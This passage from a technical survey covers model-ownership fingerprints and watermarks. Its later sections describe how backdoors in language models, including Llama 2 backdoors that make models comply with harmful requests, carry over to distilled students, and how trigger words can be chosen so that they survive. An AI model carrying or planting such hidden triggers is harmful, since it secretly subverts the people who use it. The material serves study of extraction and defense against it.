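Lukas and colleagues measured these rates for their conferrable examples, which are images altered to fool the protected model and its copies but not independent models. They made 100 examples from CIFAR-10 images and tested them on five copies and five independent models that they had not used in the search. The table shows the results for the smallest and largest pixel changes they allowed, where 1 is the full range of brightness. The threshold is the share of matches above which they would call a model a copy.

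| Largest pixel change | Copies | Independent models | Score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85% | 42% | 0.49 | 63% |
| 0.15 | 98% | 75% | 0.24 | 87% |

The score multiplies the copies' rate by the share of examples that independent models do not match. For the smaller change,

$$0.85\times(1-0.42)\approx0.49.$$

Most of the shortfall in the score comes from the independent models. The score would have risen to 0.85 if they had matched none of the examples, but only to 1 × 0.58 = 0.58 if the copies had matched all of them. Allowing larger changes made this worse, because it raised the independent models' match rate by 33 points and the copies' by only 13.

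Luck cannot explain the almost perfect scores on the models used in the search. An example that fools 42% of independent models has only about a 1 in 18,000 chance (0.58¹⁸) of fooling none of the 18 models in the search.

The 42% match rate is well above the 10% that random guessing among ten classes would produce. Lukas and colleagues found that many of their examples swap similar classes, such as cat and dog or automobile and truck. An independent model that misclassifies an altered cat will probably call it a dog, which is often the label the owner is looking for. Shared training images probably raise the rate too. An owner could try to lower the rate by keeping only examples with unlikely confusions, such as a cat mistaken for a truck.

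A high rate on independent models is tolerable if copies reliably score higher. In another test on unseen models, every copy matched more of the conferrable examples than any independent model did. With IPGuard, an earlier fingerprint, independent models matched far fewer examples, 16%, but copies matched only 18%, so the fingerprint barely separated the two groups.

### Safeguards for planted triggers

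Tan and colleagues use SSW's negative shadow model to keep triggers from firing on independent models, while T2S uses fixed triggers for this. Mei and colleagues compared both methods against two kinds of trigger made without a simulated extractor. The table shows the average percentage of triggers for which unmarked models gave the chosen answer.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
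|---|---|---|---|
| Text stamp | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Entangled with the task's features | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| SSW, starting from trained models | 3.00 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| SSW, from scratch | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| T2S | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

The CIFAR-10 rates are all well below the 10% expected from guessing, presumably because the triggers look like something other than the chosen answer. T2S, for example, uses a "truck" pattern with the answer "frog". A version of SSW, whose triggers can drift, had the highest rate, 3.00%, but this was measured in only five trials and varied considerably between them.

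The low T2S rate may depend on the choice of classes. Mei and colleagues tested copies for every pairing of CIFAR-10 classes, but they report the rate on unmarked models only for truck and frog. Independent models might match more often if the pattern were computed from cats and the chosen answer were "dog", since they tend to confuse the two. The unmarked models were versions of the protected model trained without a watermark, so the test does not cover other architectures or training data.

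For HoneypotNet, which has no negative model, Wang and colleagues suggest a threshold, such as 10%, for the share of triggered images from other classes that receive the chosen answer. That share was 52% to 93% for copies of the protected model and at most 2% for copies of the unprotected model (the rows labelled "no defense").

The paper does not specify which trigger those rows used, which makes the apparently wide margin hard to interpret. HoneypotNet computes a separate patch for each protected model, and an unprotected model has no patch of its own. If Wang and colleagues used the protected model's patch, the rows show that it rarely works on models that did not learn from the new last layer. If they used another patch, the rows are no evidence about HoneypotNet's trigger. Either way, the tested models were ResNet34 copies of the original classifier, so the rows do not show how often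 the trigger fires on independently trained models.

A test of patch sizes on CIFAR-10 is more informative because it included the original model without the new layer. The 6 by 6 pixel patch used in the main CIFAR experiments apparently had little effect on this one unmarked model, but the model's response rose abruptly when the patch was slightly larger, even though it had no planted backdoor.

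The owner also has to apply the 10% threshold to the success rate that excludes images already belonging to the chosen class. Wang and colleagues report a second rate that includes them. These images make up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set, so even a model that ignores the trigger will score about 10% on the second rate. The copies of the unprotected model scored between 9.47% and 12.47% on it, and four of the five would have exceeded the threshold.

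### How many matches are enough?

*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to set a threshold. The first uses the highest rate found among independent models, which catches most copies but may wrongly flag an independent model that scores slightly higher than those tested. The second uses the lowest rate found among copies, which protects independent models but misses weaker copies. The third averages the rates of both groups, and Liu and colleagues consider it the most sensible in practice.

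For the conferrable examples on small ImageNet photographs, where rates varied by architecture, these rules would give thresholds of 61%, 76% and 70%. Lukas and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 thresholds of 63% and 87%, which are almost exactly halfway between the average rates for copies and independent models.

Suppose an owner tests a suspect model with 100 triggers and will call it a copy if it matches at least 63. If an independent model matches each trigger with probability 0.42, the chance of a false accusation is

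$$P(X\ge63)=\sum_{j=63}^{100}\binom{100}{j}\,0.42^{\,j}\,0.58^{\,100-j}\approx1.9\times10^{-5},$$

or about 1 in 53,000. This calculation treats the triggers as 100 separate coin tosses and assumes that every independent model has the same 42% chance of matching.

Neither assumption is safe when models share training data and errors. An independent model that confuses cats and dogs in the same way as the protected model may match many cat and dog triggers at once, while another may miss most of them. Matches then come in groups, which makes very high and very low totals more common. If ρ is the correlation between matches on any two triggers, the variance of the total is

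$$np(1-p)\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big],$$

where *n* is the number of triggers and *p* the average chance of a match. With ρ = 0, the standard deviation is 4.9 matches, and 63 is more than four standard deviations above the average of 42. With ρ = 0.04, the standard deviation is 11, and 63 is less than two standard deviations above the average. The chance of a false accusation rises to roughly 3%.

A correlation of 0.04 is plausible because the match rates of independent models in the ImageNet test varied between architectures with a standard deviation of about 10 points, which is enough to produce it. The risk for a particular model can be much higher. Independent MobileNetV2 networks matched 61% of the examples in that test, and a model with that rate would have a 38% chance of matching at least 63 out of 100.

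To solve the problem, the owner needs to test more independent models rather than use more triggers. With ρ = 0.04, the standard deviation of the match rate stays near 10 points however many triggers the owner uses, because the remaining variation is between models. If ten independent models all stay below the threshold, the true rate of false accusations could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 models with no false matches.

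Those models should also vary in the ways competitors' models do. For DeepTracer, Yang and colleagues tested unmarked CIFAR-10 models against a threshold of 20%. The trigger worked at most 1% of the time on models trained on the same or similar data. The rate rose to 4.50% when the training used CutMix, a common technique that pastes part of one training image into another. DeepTracer's trigger combines features from four classes, so CutMix images may resemble it. This was still far below the threshold, but the increase would not have appeared if they had tested only models with standard training.

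Correlated errors are less of a concern for T2S because unmarked models so rarely match its triggers. To reach a threshold of 40% on CIFAR-10, an independent model would have to match the triggers more than a hundred times as often as the unmarked models did. The threshold could be that low because, apart from copies trained partly on true labels, nearly all the CIFAR-10 copies in the tests had far higher average rates.

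### Owners who want false matches

Liu and colleagues consider a dishonest accuser who wants to claim ownership of models that nobody copied. The accuser can search for triggers that work on most classifiers and register them as proof of ownership. A trusted timestamp prevents the accuser from inventing triggers after seeing a competitor's model, but it does not prevent this attack, because these triggers also work on models trained after the triggers were registered.

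To make a false claim with conferrable examples, the accuser only has to leave out the part of the search that avoids examples that also work on independent models. SSW seems to have the same weakness, since no one can tell from the finished triggers whether the owner used a negative model. Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 ownership schemes and tested false claims against several well-known ones, including conferrable examples. In realistic settings, the claims succeeded against every scheme tested. One of the falsely claimed models runs Amazon's image-recognition service, Rekognition.

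An even simpler trick works against fingerprints that only compare two models' outputs. In *FIT-Print*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) altered images to make them unusually easy, so that independent models would all classify them correctly with high confidence. The toy network had the same problem at *x*₂ = 1, where any competent model gives the expected answer. For dog breed classifiers, one fingerprinting method originally measured a distance of 0.131 between independent models and the accuser's model. With the easy images, the distance fell to 0.093, which is below the average of 0.108 for models that really were derived from the accuser's.

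Shao and colleagues propose fixing a target signature in advance and altering the test images until the protected model's outputs match it. In their tests, this caused no false alarms on independent models and still identified every reused model. Backdoor triggers also have an answer chosen in advance, but this does not by itself prevent false alarms, because an accuser can compute images that push most classifiers towards a particular class.

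A judge could test the registered triggers on independent models that the accuser has never seen and reject any set that matches too often. This should work well for T2S, whose triggers rarely fire on unmarked models. It would be harder for conferrable examples, because the judge would have to tolerate a match rate of at least 42% to accept an honest owner's fingerprint.

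## Does shadow training work for language models?

Shadow training works for language models that classify text, although it is unclear how much of the effect comes from the simulation. For models that generate text, one ownership-marking method published in 2026 simulates the extractor in a simplified way, with mixed results. Other researchers put a signal in the copy without simulation, either by predicting which data the extractor will use or by marking everything the protected model generates.

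### What changes with text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It writes an answer one token at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks a token and adds it to the text. An answer is therefore a long series of classifications, each with tens of thousands of classes or more.

An owner cannot adjust a token in small steps, as they can a pixel. The chosen answer also differs from an image model's, since it is usually a way of responding, such as refusing or writing in French, that the model has to keep up for many tokens.

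The extractor may also see only the finished text. This resembles a hard label, but it can carry more information if the service picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. If a copy *S* trains on tokens *c* drawn from the protected model's probabilities *F*, its average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim F(x)}\big[-\log S_c(x)\big]=-\sum_c F_c(x)\log S_c(x),$$

which is the cross-entropy for the full soft label. Suppose the owner raises one token's probability from 0.03 to 0.05. The most likely token stays the same, so a hard label would not show the change. In sampled text, however, the token appears five times in a hundred instead of three. The extractor's copy needs a lot of text to pick this up, because each answer contains only one draw per position. Sampling at a low temperature weakens the signal, since it makes unlikely tokens rarer still.

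### Shadow training on text classifiers

*Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation* adapts the shadow-model attack of Ge and colleagues from images to text, in a method called ATBA (adaptive transferable backdoor attack). As in the original attack, a publisher hides the trigger in a large classifier that a developer then distils.

The publisher uses the shadow model to choose trigger words. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which can be adjusted by small amounts, unlike the token itself. The shadow model's gradient gives the direction of adjustment that would make the chosen answer more likely. The publisher then looks for real tokens in roughly that direction and keeps the ones that work best on the shadow model. The publisher then trains both models again and repeats the cycle. The search covers only words associated with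 the chosen class, to keep it short.

Cheng and colleagues tested three published models with 340 million to 6.7 billion parameters. They paired each with a shadow model from the same family that had 110 to 125 million parameters. The five tasks included judging reviews, detecting offensive language and sorting news by topic. Across all 45 combinations of student and task, the trigger's success rate ranged from 60% to almost 100% and averaged 83%.

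The students of BERT-Large show what happened as the student became less like the shadow model. The figures are percentages over the five tasks.

| Student | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base (as the shadow model) | 95 | 85 | 99 |
| DistilBERT | 82 | 73 | 87 |
| ALBERT-Base | 74 | 62 | 88 |

The trigger worked best in the student that matched the shadow model, but the other two students were also smaller, which may explain part of the decline. The students in the other two families averaged between 79% and 87%. Cheng and colleagues assume that the developer uses the publisher's data set and the same general type of architecture, so these results don't cover unfamiliar data.

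Some of the triggers' success in student models may not be inherited from the teacher. For customer reviews, the BERT-Large trigger was "bonus" and "faster", words that a sentiment classifier might label positive anyway. Cheng and colleagues note that their triggers stayed active even when the teacher was clean, much like the image trigger that Wang and Zhao rebuilt. However, DistilBERT students generally responded to the triggers more often when the teacher's answers had more influence on their training, with rates between 50% and 90%, which suggests that they inherited part of the response.

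Conventional triggers, such as rare words, worked 100% of the time in the teacher but less than 20% of the time in the students. The triggers trained with a shadow model also used a different type of word, so comparing the two doesn't show what the shadow model contributed. A better test would plant those same words without a shadow model.

### Predicting the data instead

In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) studied models that generate text. They took six existing backdoors in Llama 2 models, each meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. They distilled each model using Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions.

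The students complied with 0.7% to 5.7% of requests with the trigger and 1.3% to 4.3% without it, and the trigger never raised a student's compliance by more than 3 percentage points. Five of the six teachers were a weak test because they complied with only 10% to 37% of triggered requests themselves. The sixth teacher complied with 93%, but its student complied with only 2%, which is clearer evidence that the backdoor was lost.

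De Muri and colleagues attribute the loss to the trigger words, which hardly ever occurred in the training instructions. Their alternative uses several words that are each common in the data a developer is likely to choose but seldom occur together. Each word alone slightly raises the probability of the backdoor response, usually without changing what the teacher writes. The student learns this association because it trains on the teacher's probabilities. The publisher doesn't need a shadow model but does need a good guess about which data the developer will use.

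To test this explanation, De Muri and colleagues removed every training example that contained one of the words, then gradually put them back. The backdoor transferred more strongly as they restored more of these examples.

The next table shows how much the guess matters. The publisher chose the trigger for Alpaca, but students also trained on three other data sets. In the middle columns, the number before the slash is the percentage of backdoor responses without the trigger, and the number after it is the percentage with the trigger. The last column shows how often students of a clean teacher gave harmful answers without a trigger.

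| Student's training data | Answers in French | Harmful answers | Harmful answers, clean teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (anticipated) | 1.9 / 62.8 | 1.9 / 23.9 | 10 |
| ShareGPT (conversations) | 3.5 / 13.4 | 2.2 / 7.8 | 9 |
| CodeAlpaca (programming) | 1.9 / 50.2 | 2.3 / 8.9 | 9 |
| OpenMathInstruct2 (mathematics) | 0.2 / 10.6 | 15.8 / 24.0 | 20 |

For French answers, the trigger added 61 points on the anticipated data (Alpaca), 48 on programming, and about 10 each on conversations and mathematics. The gains were larger where the trigger's words are more common. De Muri and colleagues counted the words about once in every three or four examples in Alpaca and the programming set, but only once in every nine conversations or eleven mathematics problems.

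On unanticipated data, the trigger raised the programming student's rate of harmful answers from 2.3% to 8.9%. This result is weaker than the increase suggests, because students of a clean teacher gave harmful answers 9% of the time without any trigger. The backdoored teacher had trained on extra refusals, which probably made its students unusually cautious when the trigger was absent.

Choosing words for several data sets at once raised the rate of harmful answers in ShareGPT students to 59.9% with the trigger, compared with 6.4% without it, but lowered the rate for Alpaca students from 24% to 17%. A Qwen student gave harmful answers to 63.3% of requests with the trigger, but this is less impressive because it also did so for 45.3% of requests without the trigger.

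The French backdoor also passed from Llama 2 to Mistral, a model from another company. The Mistral student answered 68.6% of triggered requests in French and 3.3% of the others. But with the backdoor for harmful answers, the trigger showed no effect in the same pair (20.7% with it and 21.1% without).

All these students learned from the teacher's next-token probabilities, which an extractor using a text-only service would not have. A student might learn the same association from enough sampled text, but De Muri and colleagues did not test this.

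If the student's training data contains the trigger, the student may learn the backdoor directly from that data rather than from the teacher. In *Inherited or Learned?* (2026), Sumit, Rahman and colleagues put a trigger in 5% of the training prompts and paired those prompts with refusals. When the trigger came at the end of the prompt, Llama and Gemma students learned to refuse from the 150 triggered examples even without a teacher. Only a small Qwen student needed the teacher.

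### Marking the text itself

An owner who puts a mark in every answer does not need a trigger, because the extractor's training data will contain the mark whatever queries the extractor sends.

One common watermark uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into two halves, "green" and "red". The protected model slightly favours green tokens, and a student trained on enough of its text acquires some of this preference. The owner then counts how often a suspect model chooses green tokens. A model that never learned from the marked text should do so about half the time. If the share is *g* over *n* different contexts, the probability of a result at least this high by chance is at most

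$$p=e^{-2n(g-1/2)^2}.$$

For example, a share of 52% over 10,000 contexts gives a *p* of about 1 in 3,000. The difficulty with conferrable examples is that independent models might share the protected model's errors. Shared errors do not matter in this calculation because the randomness comes from the key, as long as the owner fixed the key in advance.

Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, use a simulated extractor to decide which green tokens to favour. Their stand-in, a proxy model, plays the part of the shadow model. For each token the protected model might write next, they ask whether fine-tuning the proxy on that token would make the proxy more likely to choose green tokens. The answer is the product of two gradients, much like the bracket in the T2S formula. Calculating it separately for every token would take too long, so they assume that the gradients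 of different tokens' scores are equally large and do not overlap. The adjustment for token *t* then simplifies to

$$d_t=q_t\,(z_t-G),$$

where *q*ₜ is the proxy's probability for the token, *z*ₜ is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one, and *G* is the total probability of all green tokens.

Suppose the proxy assigns probability 0.50 to "therefore", 0.30 to "so", 0.15 to "thus" and 0.05 to "hence", and only "so" and "hence" are green. *G* is 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35. The adjustment is 0.30 × 0.65 = 0.195 for "so" but only 0.05 × 0.65 = 0.033 for "hence". An ordinary watermark would boost both words equally, so it would produce an odd "hence" more often.

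This is a much simpler simulation than shadow training. The proxy never trains on the protected model's answers, and the formula predicts only one step of fine-tuning. Its underlying assumption holds exactly only if fine-tuning changes just the proxy's last layer. The owner also changes only how the protected model picks tokens, not its weights.

Xu and colleagues compared their mark with the ordinary watermark, using the same key and statistical test for both. The protected model wrote solutions to 7,473 school mathematics problems, and the students trained on the text alone. In the hardest test, the student was a Llama model, the proxy was a Qwen model, and the owner could see only the student's text. Their mark identified 55 of 100 marked students and the ordinary watermark identified 24, with no false alarms among 100 unmarked students.

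The simulation therefore helped with an architecture it did not include. It gave little or no advantage with this architecture when the owner could run the check on the student's exact training text, but an owner would rarely have that text.

Both marks were also strong enough to lower the protected model's accuracy. It solved 67% of the problems with the simulated mark and 66% with the ordinary one, compared with about 80% when either mark was weaker. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) sets the stricter goal that neither the teacher nor the student should lose more than a little accuracy to such marks.

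### Other extractors and other marks

An independent test in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) was less favourable. It used 1,000 queries to copy a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters into one with 7 billion. Xu and colleagues' mark often produced no signal, including when the smaller model was simply trained on the larger model's answers. This may be partly because the test used fewer queries. Xu and colleagues used more than seven times as many, all from one subject.

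Two marks designed without a simulated extractor were also unreliable. One gave a clear signal mainly when the extractor generated follow-up questions. The other was sometimes weaker in students trained on marked text than in students trained on unmarked text. Paraphrasing the answers before training weakened the second mark further and lowered the student's accuracy by only 2 points, although the student's answers then resembled the protected model's much less.

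Other marks have passed to students without a simulated extractor. For each of two teachers, *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) trained a Llama student on 40,000 marked passages. Its detector found the mark in 79.2% and 81.1% of the students' texts, compared with 1.4% and 1.3% for students of unmarked teachers. A fingerprint based on chosen prompts can also carry over to a student. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) tested only one extracted student, a Llama model trained on a Mistral model's answers to 2,472 multiple-choice questions. The fingerprint's AUC, a measure of how well it separates copies from other models, rose from 0.31 before training to 0.88 after, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

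Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, use a stand-in model to check for a mark rather than to create it. They calculate how a small probe model's weights would change if it trained on the suspect's answers. They do the same for texts the protected model wrote with the owner's key and with 999 decoy keys. After removing the changes common to unmarked models, they find the key whose weight changes best match the suspect's. The owner's key would rank first out of 1,000 by chance 1 time in 1,000.

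They tested this on 1,200 student models with 24 architectures, each trained on 1,900 watermarked solutions to mathematics problems. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the method identified 79% of the students, while counting favoured tokens identified 29%. With a watermark that depended on a longer stretch of preceding text, the rates fell to 45% and 1.3%. The method mostly missed students that had failed to learn mathematics.

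Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduced the token count's detection rate from 43% to 7% at a 1% false-alarm rate. The new method still identified every student with the short watermark. It was much more sensitive to what else the extractor did:

- When at most 10% of the training solutions carried the longer watermark, detection was no better than chance. It exceeded 90% once three quarters carried it.
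- The mark was harder to find in material that differed from what the student had copied. With the short watermark, the check identified every student on new problems from the same mathematics collection, 74% and 14% on two other sets of mathematics problems, and only 5% on programming prompts.
- Further training on clean reasoning text reduced detection with the short watermark to 1%, while the students' accuracy in mathematics rose by almost 5 points.

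A test that used the retrained students' weights and original training text still detected the watermark in 82% of them, but an owner checking a competitor's online service would normally have neither the weights nor the text.

### The distillation dispute of 2026

Companies are already using text watermarks. According to Chang and colleagues, Anthropic watermarks the text of Claude models released since August 2026.

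In a joint advisory in September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies consider distillation a legitimate technique but object to using it to extract restricted capabilities in breach of the providers' terms.

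*US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the agencies want providers to subtly alter their answers to requests that are almost certainly malicious, without telling the user. Xu and colleagues likewise expect owners to mark only suspicious traffic, so that ordinary customers still get the best answers. But the agencies say that the accused companies spread their requests over several providers and look for signs of countermeasures. Training data collected this way may contain only a small share of text with any one owner's mark, and the marks of Xu and colleagues and of Chang and colleagues both weaken when that share is small.

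The agencies believe that large-scale distillation has saved the accused companies time and money in developing frontier models. Ownership marks could not test that claim, because they can show that a model learned from another model's answers but not how much it gained from them.
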